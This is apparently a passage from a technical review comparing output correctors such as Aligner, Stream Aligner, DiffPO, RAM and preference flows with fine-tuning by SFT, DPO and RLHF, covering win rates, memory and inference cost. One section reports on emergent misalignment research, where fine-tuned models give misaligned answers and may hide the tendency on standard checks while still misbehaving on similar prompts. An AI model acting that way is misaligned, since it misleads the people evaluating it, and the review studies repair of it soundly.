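Most later work on flows and preferences concerns image generators that are flow models. Such a generator starts from random noise and moves it along a velocity field until it becomes an image. The methods below use preferences to change that movement, so they couldn't correct a picture from a service that returns only the final image. PFM starts from a finished sample and requires no information about how the base model made it.

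In *PC-Flow*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on relative preferences and use it to guide a generator with frozen weights toward preferred images. They report results comparable to DPO's with significantly fewer training resources.

Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, apply a similar idea to diffusion models. Their guidance network estimates the reward of the finished image from an unfinished one, and the gradient of that estimate steers the generator. On PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, guidance raised the score of a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL from 22.14 to 23.08. The best fine-tuning method in the comparison reached 23.06 but took 234 GPU-hours to train, while the guidance network took 92. For flow-matching generators, the paper uses a different, training-free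 method that shifts the velocity toward finished images with high rewards. This method raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 22.30 to 23.14.

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes VGG-Flow, which fine-tunes the generator's own velocity field. The method penalises changes to the field, so the best change at each point, according to optimal control theory, is a multiple of the gradient of expected future reward. After 400 updates to Stable Diffusion 3, a score for visual appeal rose from 5.99 to 8.24, while a measure of variety fell only from 23.1 to 22.1. Another method, which maximised the reward directly, raised the appeal score to 10.00 but reduced variety to 5.6.

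In September 2026, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, proposed a way to fine-tune a flow generator on a fixed set of comparison pairs. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be a running average of earlier versions of the field and $d$ the change that the current version makes to it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big\|v_{\text{old}}+\beta d-u\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{l}\big\|v_{\text{old}}-\beta d-u\big\|^2$$

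where $u$ is the correct velocity for a training image, and the two averages are over preferred and dispreferred images. The best change is therefore one that fits preferred images when added and dispreferred images when subtracted. Both terms are squares, so the loss can't fall below zero. A simplified form of FlowDPO, an adaptation of DPO to flow models, subtracts the error on dispreferred images instead, and its loss can fall without limit as the model gets worse at producing them.

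When the preference pairs came from the generator itself, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes, and FlowDPO scored 0.81. On rendering legible text, FlowCPO scored 0.87 and FlowDPO 0.74. With pairs from other sources, the results were mixed, and fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did better on several reward measures. The source of the pairs is also relevant to PFM's text experiment, because the theory assumes they are sampled from the base model, and the IMDB reviews were not.

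### Long text

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that PFM depends on a fixed-size vector and leave long text to future research. The vector has 1,024 numbers whether it represents a two-line review or a page of instructions, so a longer text leaves less room for each name, figure or line of code. A small error in the vector could change any of these when the decoder turns it back into text.

A limited search found no later preference flow that rewrites long text. The closest result, *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models* (2026), is about speech and tunes the generator with a version of DPO that uses the flow's prediction errors instead of probabilities. Flows that act directly on words or edits would avoid the autoencoder, and some may exist under other names. Nahim and colleagues list flow matching in discrete spaces, such as sequences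 of words, as an emerging direction in reinforcement learning.

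## Correction compared with fine-tuning the base model

A developer who has preference data and access to a model's weights can fine-tune the model or train a corrector for it. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same data and the same base model, and the corrector should not start from a stronger network than the model it corrects. It also has to include the cost of training, which developers pay once, and the cost of running the system, which they pay for every answer. Kim and colleagues' robot tests, in which a preference flow and DPO scored within a point of each other, came fairly close to this standard. The comparisons on text fall further short of it.

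### Aligner against SFT, RLHF and DPO

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF and DPO, then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with the original Alpaca-7B's answers after Aligner had corrected them. They first used their own correction data, then repeated the RLHF and DPO comparisons with three public sets of comparison pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF contains answers that Alpaca-7B wrote, many of them to risky questions. HH-RLHF contains conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The table gives Aligner's net win rates, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

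| Training data | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' corrections | +23.1% / +0.4% | +24.4% / +21.9% | +49.1% / +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no result | +8.7% / +8.8% | +33.3% / +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | no result | +9.6% / +3.4% | +5.6% / +30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | no result | +25.5% / +13.1% | +27.2% / +6.1% |

The corrector leads in all 18 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, but the first row seems to cover only one of the two test sets, HarmfulQA. In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues give the same six numbers for HarmfulQA alone and smaller ones for BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, the corrector's lead in helpfulness was 2.4% over SFT, 0.3% over RLHF and 24.1% over DPO. Averaged over both sets, its lead over SFT is about 13% in helpfulness and less than half a percent in harmlessness.

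SFT is the most informative comparison because it uses the same loss as the corrector but doesn't show the model a draft. On BeaverTails, seeing the draft made almost no difference. Training Alpaca-7B to imitate good answers made it as harmless as the corrected system on both BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and the corrector was clearly better only in helpfulness on HarmfulQA. The table has no SFT results for the public datasets, where SFT would mean training on the preferred answers.

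Two other differences favour the corrector. Aligner-7B starts from Llama 2, while Alpaca-7B is a fine-tuned version of Meta's earlier LLaMA model, so some of the gain may come from a better pretrained network. The corrected system also runs two 7-billion-parameter models for every answer, while the fine-tuned system runs one. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same corrections. It would also help to adapt the control used by Vernikos and colleagues, by training a second Llama 2 model of the corrector's size on the same targets without showing it any drafts.

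### An independent test on Llama 3

*DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared correctors with fine-tuning on two versions of a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. One version had SFT on general chat data, and the other was Meta's own Instruct version. For Aligner, it used the ready-made 7-billion-parameter corrector without retraining it. SimPO, one of the fine-tuning methods, is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks.

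| Method | SFT version: AlpacaEval 2 | SFT version: MT-Bench | Instruct version: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct version: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 22.1% | 6.21 | 36.8% | 6.78 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 29.8% | 6.59 | 47.2% | 6.90 |
| Fine-tuned with SimPO | 32.3% | 6.62 | 52.6% | 7.05 |
| Corrected by Aligner-7B | 20.4% | 4.88 | 32.5% | 4.82 |
| Corrected by MetaAligner | 19.8% | 4.46 | 20.8% | 4.50 |
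| Corrected by DiffPO-8B | 36.2% | 6.96 | 36.4% | 7.02 |
| Corrected by DiffPO-9B | 49.7% | 7.45 | 55.8% | 7.40 |

In Chen and colleagues' test, Aligner made the answers worse on all four measures, while both fine-tuning methods made them better. Ji and colleagues, however, found that Aligner-7B improved the MT-Bench answers of all eleven older base models, by 14.4% on average. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the base models differ. Chen and colleagues also didn't retrain Aligner, so their test doesn't compare the methods on equal data, but it does test the use Ji and colleagues recommend, which is putting a finished corrector behind a new model.

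A corrector can help weak models and harm strong ones. Suppose it repairs 80% of bad drafts and spoils 5% of good ones. If 40% of the base model's answers are bad, the corrector reduces this share to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11%. If only 2% are bad, the same corrector raises the share to 5.3%. The break-even point is 5.9%, and if the base model's share of bad answers is lower than that, the corrector increases it.

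This probably doesn't explain the whole drop on MT-Bench, which is nearly two points for the Instruct version. MT-Bench tasks have a second turn that depends on the first, and Ji and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work.

To train their own corrector, DiffPO, Chen and colleagues collected six answers per question from different models and ranked them with the reward model ArmoRM. They then trained DiffPO to turn each of the lower five answers into the best one. These are comparison pairs because the six answers are independent, so one would expect the corrector to write new answers and keep little of the draft.

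The results for DiffPO-8B fit this expectation. It was built from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scores 36.8% on AlpacaEval 2 by itself. The two base models started almost 15 points apart and scored 36.2% and 36.4% after correction, so the corrector seems to have brought both to the level of the model it was built from. The Instruct version therefore did not improve on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO raised its score by more than 10 points. On MT-Bench, however, DiffPO-8B did slightly better than DPO.

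DiffPO-9B has the highest score in every column, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their method beats fine-tuning even though they trained it only once for all base models. But this corrector started from Gemma 2 9B, a different model, and the table has no row in which Gemma 2 answers the questions alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting the drafts and how much from having Gemma 2 write the answers. Chen and colleagues also report helpfulness and harmlessness scores on HH-RLHF, but these come from ArmoRM, the reward model that also chose the training targets.

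### The training-cost claim

According to Ji and colleagues, training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and training it with RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the factors are 1.125 and 2.25. Ji and colleagues calculated all four factors from model sizes rather than measuring them. They give their assumptions in a footnote but don't show the calculation. The usual way of counting memory for training with the Adam optimiser reproduces all four exactly.

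In mixed-precision training, each weight that training changes takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's full-precision copy and two running averages. A frozen weight takes up 2 bytes. A corrector is a single trained model, so it needs 16 bytes per parameter. DPO trains one model and keeps a frozen reference, which makes 18. Classic RLHF trains two of its four networks and freezes the other two, which makes 36. The factors for a 70-billion-parameter model are then

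$$\frac{70\times 18}{7\times 16}=11.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{70\times 36}{7\times 16}=22.5$$

The claim covers memory for weights, gradients and optimiser, not training time. A factor of ten in each number comes from comparing a 70-billion-parameter model with a corrector a tenth of its size. At equal size, DPO needs an eighth more memory than the corrector, and SFT needs the same amount. Ji and colleagues leave SFT out of the claim, although it came closest to the corrector on helpfulness and harmlessness combined.

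The first version of the paper gives different factors, 16.67 for DPO and 30.7 for RLHF. It also gives 1.66 and 5.71 for a model one-tenth the size, with 7 billion parameters. These four figures can't all be right if resources grow in proportion to model size, because the DPO factor is ten times higher for the larger model but the RLHF factor is only about five times higher.

Both versions assume that preference training updates every weight. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

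$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ have a shared inner dimension (the rank) of 16, then $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000 parameters, compared with 67 million in $W$. With an adapter, DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. The table shows the sum for adapters with 0.5% as many parameters as the model.

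| Training run | Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser |
|---|---|
| 7B corrector, all weights | 112 GB |
| 70B model with RLHF, all weights | 2,520 GB |
| 70B model with DPO, all weights | 1,260 GB |
| 70B model with DPO, adapter only | 146 GB |
| 7B corrector, adapter only | 15 GB |

An adapter cuts the memory needed for DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model from 11.25 times that of fully training the corrector to 1.3 times. If the corrector uses an adapter too, the ratio rises back to ten, but many more groups can then run both jobs. The DPO model in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses such adapters. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) also trains with DPO, and all its experiments ran on machines with two consumer graphics cards.

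Adapters save much less computation than memory, because every training example still has to pass forward and backward through all 70 billion weights. Training a small corrector is therefore still faster, and it saves more if one corrector serves several base models. But the memory count omits the work of writing the corrections, which people and GPT-4 had to do, and the computation needed to run the corrector with every answer.

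### Training the base model on its own corrections

A developer can also combine the two methods. The corrector rewrites the base model's answers to a large set of questions, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on the rewritten answers. The base model can then answer users without the corrector, although fine-tuning requires access to its weights.

In principle nothing is lost. SFT on corrected answers minimises

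$$-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y'\mid x)\big]$$

over the new model $p$, with the old base model $\pi_\theta$ and the corrector $\mu$ held fixed. The minimum is at $p=\pi'$, the composed distribution of base model and corrector from the analysis of Aligner's loss. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the same answers, equally often, as the two-model system. In practice it has to generalise from the training questions to new ones, and it has to write in one pass what previously took a draft and a revision.

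Ji and colleagues liken repeated rounds of this to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to alternate between strengthening a model with outside help and training it to reproduce the stronger behaviour alone. But repetition with an unchanged corrector soon stops helping. In the earlier calculation, the corrector lowers the share of bad answers from 40% to 11% in the first round and 6.7% in the second, before it settles at 5.9%. A model that starts with 2% bad answers rises to the same 5.9%, because after enough rounds the result depends only on the corrector.

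In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues tested a single round, which they called "weak-to-strong generalization", a term for improving a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They took questions from Aligner's training set and used the corrected answers in three ways. SFT trained on the corrected answers alone, while RLHF and DPO treated each corrected answer as preferred to its draft. The Alpaca2 models are versions of Llama 2 that Ji and colleagues trained to follow instructions, without safety training. The net win rates below are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, with helpfulness first.

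| Trained model and corrector | SFT | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | +14.0% / +63.7% | −38.9% / +62.6% | −51.3% / +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | +28.4% / +59.6% | +21.6% / +43.9% | −9.6% / +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B, Aligner-13B | +8.2% / +61.6% | no result | no result |

SFT improved both helpfulness and harmlessness for all three models. Every method made the answers much less harmful, but DPO reduced helpfulness for both models it trained, and RLHF reduced it for Alpaca-7B. RLHF's average helpfulness gain for the 13-billion-parameter model comes entirely from BeaverTails, where it gained 46.0%. It lost 2.9% on HarmfulQA.

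The Alpaca-7B row allows a rough comparison between retraining the model and keeping the corrector in place. Aligner-7B's corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers had net win rates of +36.5% in helpfulness and +58.9% in harmlessness over the originals. The retrained model's were +14.0% and +63.7%, a slightly larger gain in harmlessness but less than half the gain in helpfulness. It took no more compute to run than the original model. Both systems were measured against the original model's answers, and the difference between their net win rates may not match the result of a direct comparison.

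Ji and colleagues observe that RLHF and DPO made the models conservative and their answers less informative. They suggest that learning a reward and then optimising it adds noise and loses information. This explanation can't account for the DPO results, because DPO has no separate reward model and reduced helpfulness more than RLHF did.

A more likely cause is the difference in what SFT and DPO train the model to do. When a question is harmful, the most consistent difference between a draft and its correction is that the correction is more cautious. SFT trains the model to reproduce the correction, so it doesn't push the model to be more cautious than that. Because DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, it can keep increasing caution until the model is more guarded than any correction in the data.

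These losses also cast doubt on Aligner's lead over DPO in the earlier comparison. Here, DPO made Alpaca-7B far less helpful. If DPO also harmed the model in the earlier comparison, that harm accounts for much of Aligner's 49.1% lead in helpfulness. By contrast, DPO improved both versions of Llama 3 in Chen and colleagues' tests.

The label "weak-to-strong" also overstates what the experiment shows. Aligner-7B and Alpaca-7B are the same size. According to a footnote, Alpaca-7B wrote the drafts for all the training data, so the two larger models learned from edited versions of a smaller model's answers rather than from corrections of their own answers. The correctors had learned from GPT-4 and human editors, who were not weak teachers. The table also has no row for a model trained directly on the human and GPT-4 corrections that already existed for the questions in Aligner's training set.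 That control would show whether passing the supervision through a corrector adds anything.

The conference version replaces this experiment with a three-round one. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B on the three successive rounds of PKU-SafeRLHF data, once with PPO and once with DPO. For comparison, they trained a new corrector on each round's data, used it to rewrite the current model's answers, and paired each answer with its rewrite for further RLHF or DPO. In their plot, the models trained with correctors became more helpful in every round and also became safer, while those trained with the ordinary pipelines became more helpful but stayed unsafe.

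Ji and colleagues attribute this to the source of the preference pairs. In an ordinary pipeline, the preference data may contain answers quite unlike the current model's. This makes the reward model unreliable, and the errors build up from round to round. Rewrites of the model's latest answers stay closer to what it produces.

The explanation is plausible, but it attributes the result to fresh data rather than to correction itself. Sampling two answers from the current model and ranking them with a reward model also produces fresh pairs, without a corrector, but the plot doesn't include this option. The plot also covers only one small model. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, so the results for PPO and DPO depend heavily on which labels they optimise.

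### Corrected examples and merely good ones

If the trained model never sees the draft, it may not matter whether its training examples are corrections. *Correct, Don't Delete* tests something close to this in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The main experiments fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of harmless chats. On 56 open-ended questions with no common medical theme, a judge model then rated 28.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned.

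To repair the model, the study trained it for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set paired some of the original medical questions with corrected answers. The second contained good answers to other medical questions, and the third contained ordinary chats.

| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
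| Ordinary chats | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Good answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

The corrected answers and the merely good answers repaired the model about equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.5 to +1.3 percentage points, and the medical answers differed by about two points. Neither set restored quality to the original Qwen model's score of 85.5.

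Correction did seem to have an advantage when it happened before the harmful fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% when a quarter of the bad examples were deleted, 23.1% when good answers to new medical questions were added in their place, and 19.5% when the original examples were corrected instead. The gap between the last two was statistically clear in the first three training runs. In three more runs it was larger, at 6.6 points, but varied too much to count as a replication.

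This result may not carry over to a corrector that rewrites a model's own drafts, because the bad answers came from a dataset, not from the model being corrected, and training changed only a very small adapter in one layer. It does agree with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who found that when training used only the better answers, GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers worked better than its edits. For SFT, then, a corrector may be just a convenient source of good answers, and a stronger model that answers the same questions from scratch might do as well.

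The bad answers can still be useful if the training objective includes them. In *Emergent Alignment*, supervised training on good examples alone failed to steer models away from misaligned behaviour. A hybrid loss that also contains a DPO term, with misaligned answers as the negative examples, succeeded and made fine-tuning only about 3% longer. In Ji and colleagues' weak-to-strong table, by contrast, SFT worked and DPO did damage. The results may differ because the hybrid loss adds DPO to other training, with a coefficient of 0.1, instead of relying on it alone.

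Keeping the corrector after training may also improve safety. *Correct, Don't Delete* leaves open whether repair removes the bad tendency or only suppresses it. It cites evidence that, after harmless fine-tuning, a model can pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts resembling the harmful training data. A corrector that processes every answer could fix the misaligned ones.

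## What correction costs at inference

A corrector that stays in deployment has to run on every answer. The operator pays for the extra computation and for the memory to hold a second model. Users also wait longer, because the corrector can't start until the base model has finished its draft. A small corrector keeps the operator's expenses low but barely shortens the wait.

### Computation, memory and the wait for the first word

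By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a question has 50 tokens, the draft 250 and the correction 200, a base model with 70 billion parameters takes 2 × 70 billion × 300, or 42 trillion, operations to read the question and write the draft. A 7-billion-parameter corrector reads the question and the draft and writes the correction, a total of 500 tokens, which takes 7 trillion operations and adds about 17% to the computation. If the base model also has 7 billion parameters, its draft takes only 4.2 trillion operations, and the same corrector adds 167%.

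In general, with $P_c$ and $P_b$ for the sizes of the corrector and the base model, and $q$, $d$ and $c$ for the lengths of question, draft and correction, the added share is

$$\frac{P_c}{P_b}\left(1+\frac{c}{q+d}\right)$$

With the lengths above, the bracket is 1.67. The three sizes of Aligner would then add the following:

| Corrector | 70B base model | 13B base model | 7B base model |
|---|---|---|---|
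| 2B | 5% | 26% | 48% |
| 7B | 17% | 90% | 167% |
| 13B | 31% | 167% | 310% |

A corrector adds a much smaller share of compute when the base model reasons at length before it answers, because the corrector reads only the final answer. If a 70B model generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the same draft, a 7B corrector adds about 2% to the inference compute.

At 2 bytes per weight, a 7B corrector takes up 14 GB of memory. Adding it increases the memory needed for weights by 10% if the base model is 70B and doubles it if the base model is 7B. Each model also stores intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. For Llama 2 7B, from which Ji and colleagues built Aligner-7B, these take up about half a megabyte per token, so 50 simultaneous corrections of 500 tokens need another 13 GB. An operator who uses the base model through an API needs memory only for the corrector.

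Waiting time has to be calculated separately, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Suppose the base model takes 50 milliseconds per written token, the corrector takes 5, and reading takes no time. Without a corrector, the first word appears almost immediately and the last after 12.5 seconds. With one, the screen stays empty for 12.5 seconds while the base model finishes its answer, and the whole corrected answer then arrives within a second. A program that needs the complete answer before it can continue waits only 8% longer. A person watching a chat window can't start reading for 12.5 seconds, and a smaller corrector would not shorten that delay.

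The second that the corrector takes could be shortened further. In speculative sampling, a fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. A corrector could check the draft in the same way, since the draft is already a good guess at its output. In the boiled-egg example, one pass would confirm "Boil the egg for" and replace "three" with "ten", and a second pass would confirm the remaining 13 words. This works well only if the corrector copies most of the draft.

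### A corrected small model or a larger one

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Aligner adds computation at inference but consider the increase tolerable. They found that it takes roughly as long to run as Llama 2 chat models of the same size, as one would expect from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. To speed up correction, they suggest using existing inference software, shrinking the corrector to around 0.5 billion parameters, and developing a version that corrects segments of an answer in parallel.

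They also argue that a corrected small model can replace a larger one and answer faster. In their comparison on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, and Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat. The example's token counts show how much computation each system would need.

| System | Operations per answer | Memory for weights |
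|---|---|---|
| 13B model alone | 7.8 trillion | 26 GB |
| 7B model with 7B corrector | 11.2 trillion | 28 GB |
| 70B model alone | 42 trillion | 140 GB |
| 13B model with 13B corrector | 20.8 trillion | 52 GB |

The corrected 7B model answers harmful questions better than the 13B model, but it uses 44% more computation and slightly more memory. If writing time per token is proportional to model size, both finish at about the same time, but the 13B model produces its first word much sooner. The corrected 13B model uses half the computation of the 70B model and just over a third of the memory, and its answers are nearly as good by this measure. Both test sets consist mostly of harmful questions, though, where a good reply needs tact more than knowledge. A 70B model's advantage would probably be larger on questions of fact.

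### Correcting one sentence at a time

The wait becomes shorter if the corrector can begin before the draft is complete. *Stream Aligner* runs both models in a loop:

1. The base model receives the question and the answer so far, and writes one more sentence.
2. The corrector receives the same text and the new sentence. It either copies the sentence or rewrites it.
3. The corrected sentence joins the answer, and the loop starts again. It ends when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches a maximum length.

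The corrector is trained with Aligner's loss, but its input also includes the answer so far. Each training example contains a question, the beginning of an answer, the next sentence and a corrected version of that sentence. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the corrections.

The advantage of sentence-level correction over Aligner is that the base model continues from corrected text. In one training example, the task is to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The base model converts the number to 2,989, the corrector changes this to 2,485, and the base model can then divide the right number. (Both numbers leave a remainder of 5.) Aligner's corrector would have to redo the rest of the calculation on its own. However, a sentence-level corrector must correct each sentence before the rest of the answer is written, and it can't take back a sentence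 the user has already read.

The method doesn't need the base model's weights or probabilities, but it does need a model that can continue a partly written answer, which not every chat service allows. The repeated calls can also greatly increase the number of tokens the base model processes. Suppose the 250-token draft has ten sentences, and the corrector shortens each from 25 tokens to 20. If the service processes all the text again on every call, the base model handles 1,650 tokens instead of 300. If the service stores its earlier results, the base model handles 480 at most, because the only extra text it processes is the sentences that the corrector changed.

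*Stream Aligner* reports that the first token takes ten times longer to arrive with Aligner than with Stream Aligner. This agrees with the example, where Stream Aligner's corrector can start after one sentence out of ten. With the same base model and correctors of equal size, Stream Aligner's time per token was 0.80 times Aligner's. The paper attributes this to the small, fast corrector producing a larger share of the tokens. But in the published algorithm both models write every sentence, just as both write the whole answer in Aligner. A more likely explanation is that the corrector lengthens the sentences. Time per token can then fall while total time rises, and an answer more than 25% longer than Aligner's would take longer to finish.

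The quality results depend heavily on the number of rounds, meaning how many sentences the loop has corrected. These are the net win rates of a 2B corrector over Llama2-70B-Chat's own answers:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

The paper's headline figures come from round seven, which has the best harmlessness score. In round six, the judge rated the corrected answers as more harmful than the originals, and a 48-point swing between neighbouring rounds suggests a very noisy measurement. The paper calls the evaluation unstable. It attributes the fall in helpfulness in later rounds to answers becoming too wordy.

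For comparison, the Stream Aligner paper lists gains of 21.3% in helpfulness and 7.2% in harmlessness for Aligner. Ji and colleagues report the same figures for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner was tested on questions from a different dataset. The two correctors therefore seem to have been tested on different questions, so the difference between their scores is little evidence of which is better.

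The mathematics results are better evidence, because both methods corrected the same base model on the same kind of problem, with 700 test problems from the three easiest levels of MATH. With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the base model, a 2B sentence-level corrector gained about as much accuracy as a 70B Aligner. A 70B corrector gained 3.6 points after 15 rounds, almost the same as an 8B one. Corrector size mattered more with the weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct, where an 8B corrector raised accuracy by 11.3 points and a 2B corrector raised it by 6.1 points in nearly half the time. This pattern makes sense if the corrector mainly catches wrong steps and the base model does the rest of the problem-solving.

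### Choosing tokens without a draft

The Residual Alignment Model (RAM), which *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) introduces, removes the draft altogether. Importance sampling draws samples from one distribution and weights them so that they represent another. Here the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ supplies the samples and a small language model $Q$, the residual aligner, supplies the weights:

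$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with $Q$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$. An answer is likely under the combination only if it has a high probability under both models. Since $Q$ does not take a draft as input, RAM is a form of steering, like PITA, and not correction in the strict sense. It is included here because it is meant to do the same job as Aligner without the delay.

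Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log Q(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log Q(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the first average runs over good answers and the second over the base model's own. The base model can write its answers once in advance, so it takes up no memory during training. With comparison pairs, the preferred response plays the good answer and the dispreferred response the base model's.

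The derivation sets $\alpha=1$ and then relaxes it. At $\alpha=1$ the expression is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the combined system's supervised loss, so minimizing it doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the loss. At $\alpha=0$ it is an upper bound and is the same as ordinary SFT of the small model. In the paper's experiments, the choice of $\alpha$ between 0.00001 and 0.1 made little difference. These values are all near zero, so the residual aligner is probably close to a small model trained to imitate good answers.

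To produce text, RAM repeats three steps for every token:

1. The base model proposes several candidates for the next token, sampled from its own probabilities.
2. The residual aligner gives each candidate a weight, its own probability for that token.
3. The program rescales the weights to add up to one and picks a candidate at random accordingly.

Suppose the text so far is "Boil the egg for". The base model gives "three", "ten" and "five" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the residual aligner gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03. With many candidates, RAM therefore picks "ten" 67% of the time, compared with 30% for the base model alone.

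The paper claims that this procedure samples exactly from the formula for whole answers. The proof treats token positions as independent, which they aren't in a language model. Say an answer has two words, the first is A or B, and both models give each a probability of one half. After A, both models are certain of the same second word. After B, both split evenly between the same two words. Because both models are certain after A, the formula makes answers that begin with A twice as likely in total as those that begin with B, so they should appear two thirds of the time. The token-by-token procedure picks A only half the time, because it can't account for later words. PITA's guidance model is meant to account for them.

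The program also uses the base model's choice instead of the residual aligner's when their next-token distributions differ by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. This rule protects against mistakes by a very small model, but it also switches the residual aligner off where the two models differ most. In the egg example, the divergence is about 0.76 nats, so the program would use the base model's choice, usually "three".

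RAM requires access to the base model's next-token distribution at every step, and both models must use the same vocabulary. That rules out text-only APIs and even some pairs from one family, such as Llama 2 with Llama 3. RAM needs less computation than Aligner because the small model processes the question and answer once, with no separate draft to read. In the earlier example, a 7B residual aligner would add 10% to the computation of a 70B base model. The first word should appear almost as soon as it does without RAM, but the paper reports no timings.

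For the quality comparison, the researchers trained their own Aligners at the same sizes as the residual aligners, 1B for Llama and 3B for Qwen. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are win rates against GPT-4's answers on the instruction test and against the preferred responses in HH-RLHF on the helpfulness test.

| Test and base model | Base model alone | With Aligner | With RAM |
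|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 8.6% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 14B after SFT | 17.5% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 68.0% | 55.3% | 72.2% |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5 14B after DPO | 74.5% | 60.1% | 75.4% |

Aligner makes the answers worse in all four rows, and RAM makes them slightly better. The gains are modest for tests of this size. The helpfulness test has only 300 questions, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

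Aligner's losses are too large to be noise, but they come from conditions that suit it badly. Its training targets were independent answers rather than edits of the draft, so the corrector answers about as well as a small model can. On the instruction test, a 1B Llama model with SFT scored 1.4% by itself, close to the 2.8% that the 8B model scored after a 1B Aligner rewrote its answers. RAM avoids this collapse because the base model still proposes every token.

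### What a preference flow adds

Kim and colleagues' 1.2% figure for their text flow covers only trained parameters. At inference, the system runs the encoder on the finished draft, evaluates the velocity field at least once per solver step, and runs the decoder to write the new review token by token. As with Aligner, the user has to wait for the whole draft.

According to its published name, the autoencoder is a version of T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. The complete add-on is therefore about six times the size of the GPT-2 model whose reviews it corrects. If the encoder and decoder each have half the parameters, processing a 250-token draft and writing 200 new tokens takes about 350 billion operations, nearly five times the 74 billion GPT-2 uses for the draft.

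The flow network's share of the compute depends on the number of solver steps, which Kim and colleagues don't report. The 2-operations rule doesn't apply to this network, because an image network reuses each weight at many positions. On a 32 × 32 grid, one evaluation takes at most about 3 billion operations, so 24 evaluations could take as much compute as GPT-2's draft. Running five passes, which gave the best scores, multiplies only the flow network's compute, because the program applies the flow repeatedly to the same vector and decodes it once at the end.

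None of these overheads grows with the size of the base model. With a 70B base model, the same autoencoder would add less than 1% to the computation, far less than Aligner-7B. A preference flow could then correct answers with very little extra computation, provided that a vector of 1,024 numbers could hold the answers such a model gives.

### What else the same computation buys

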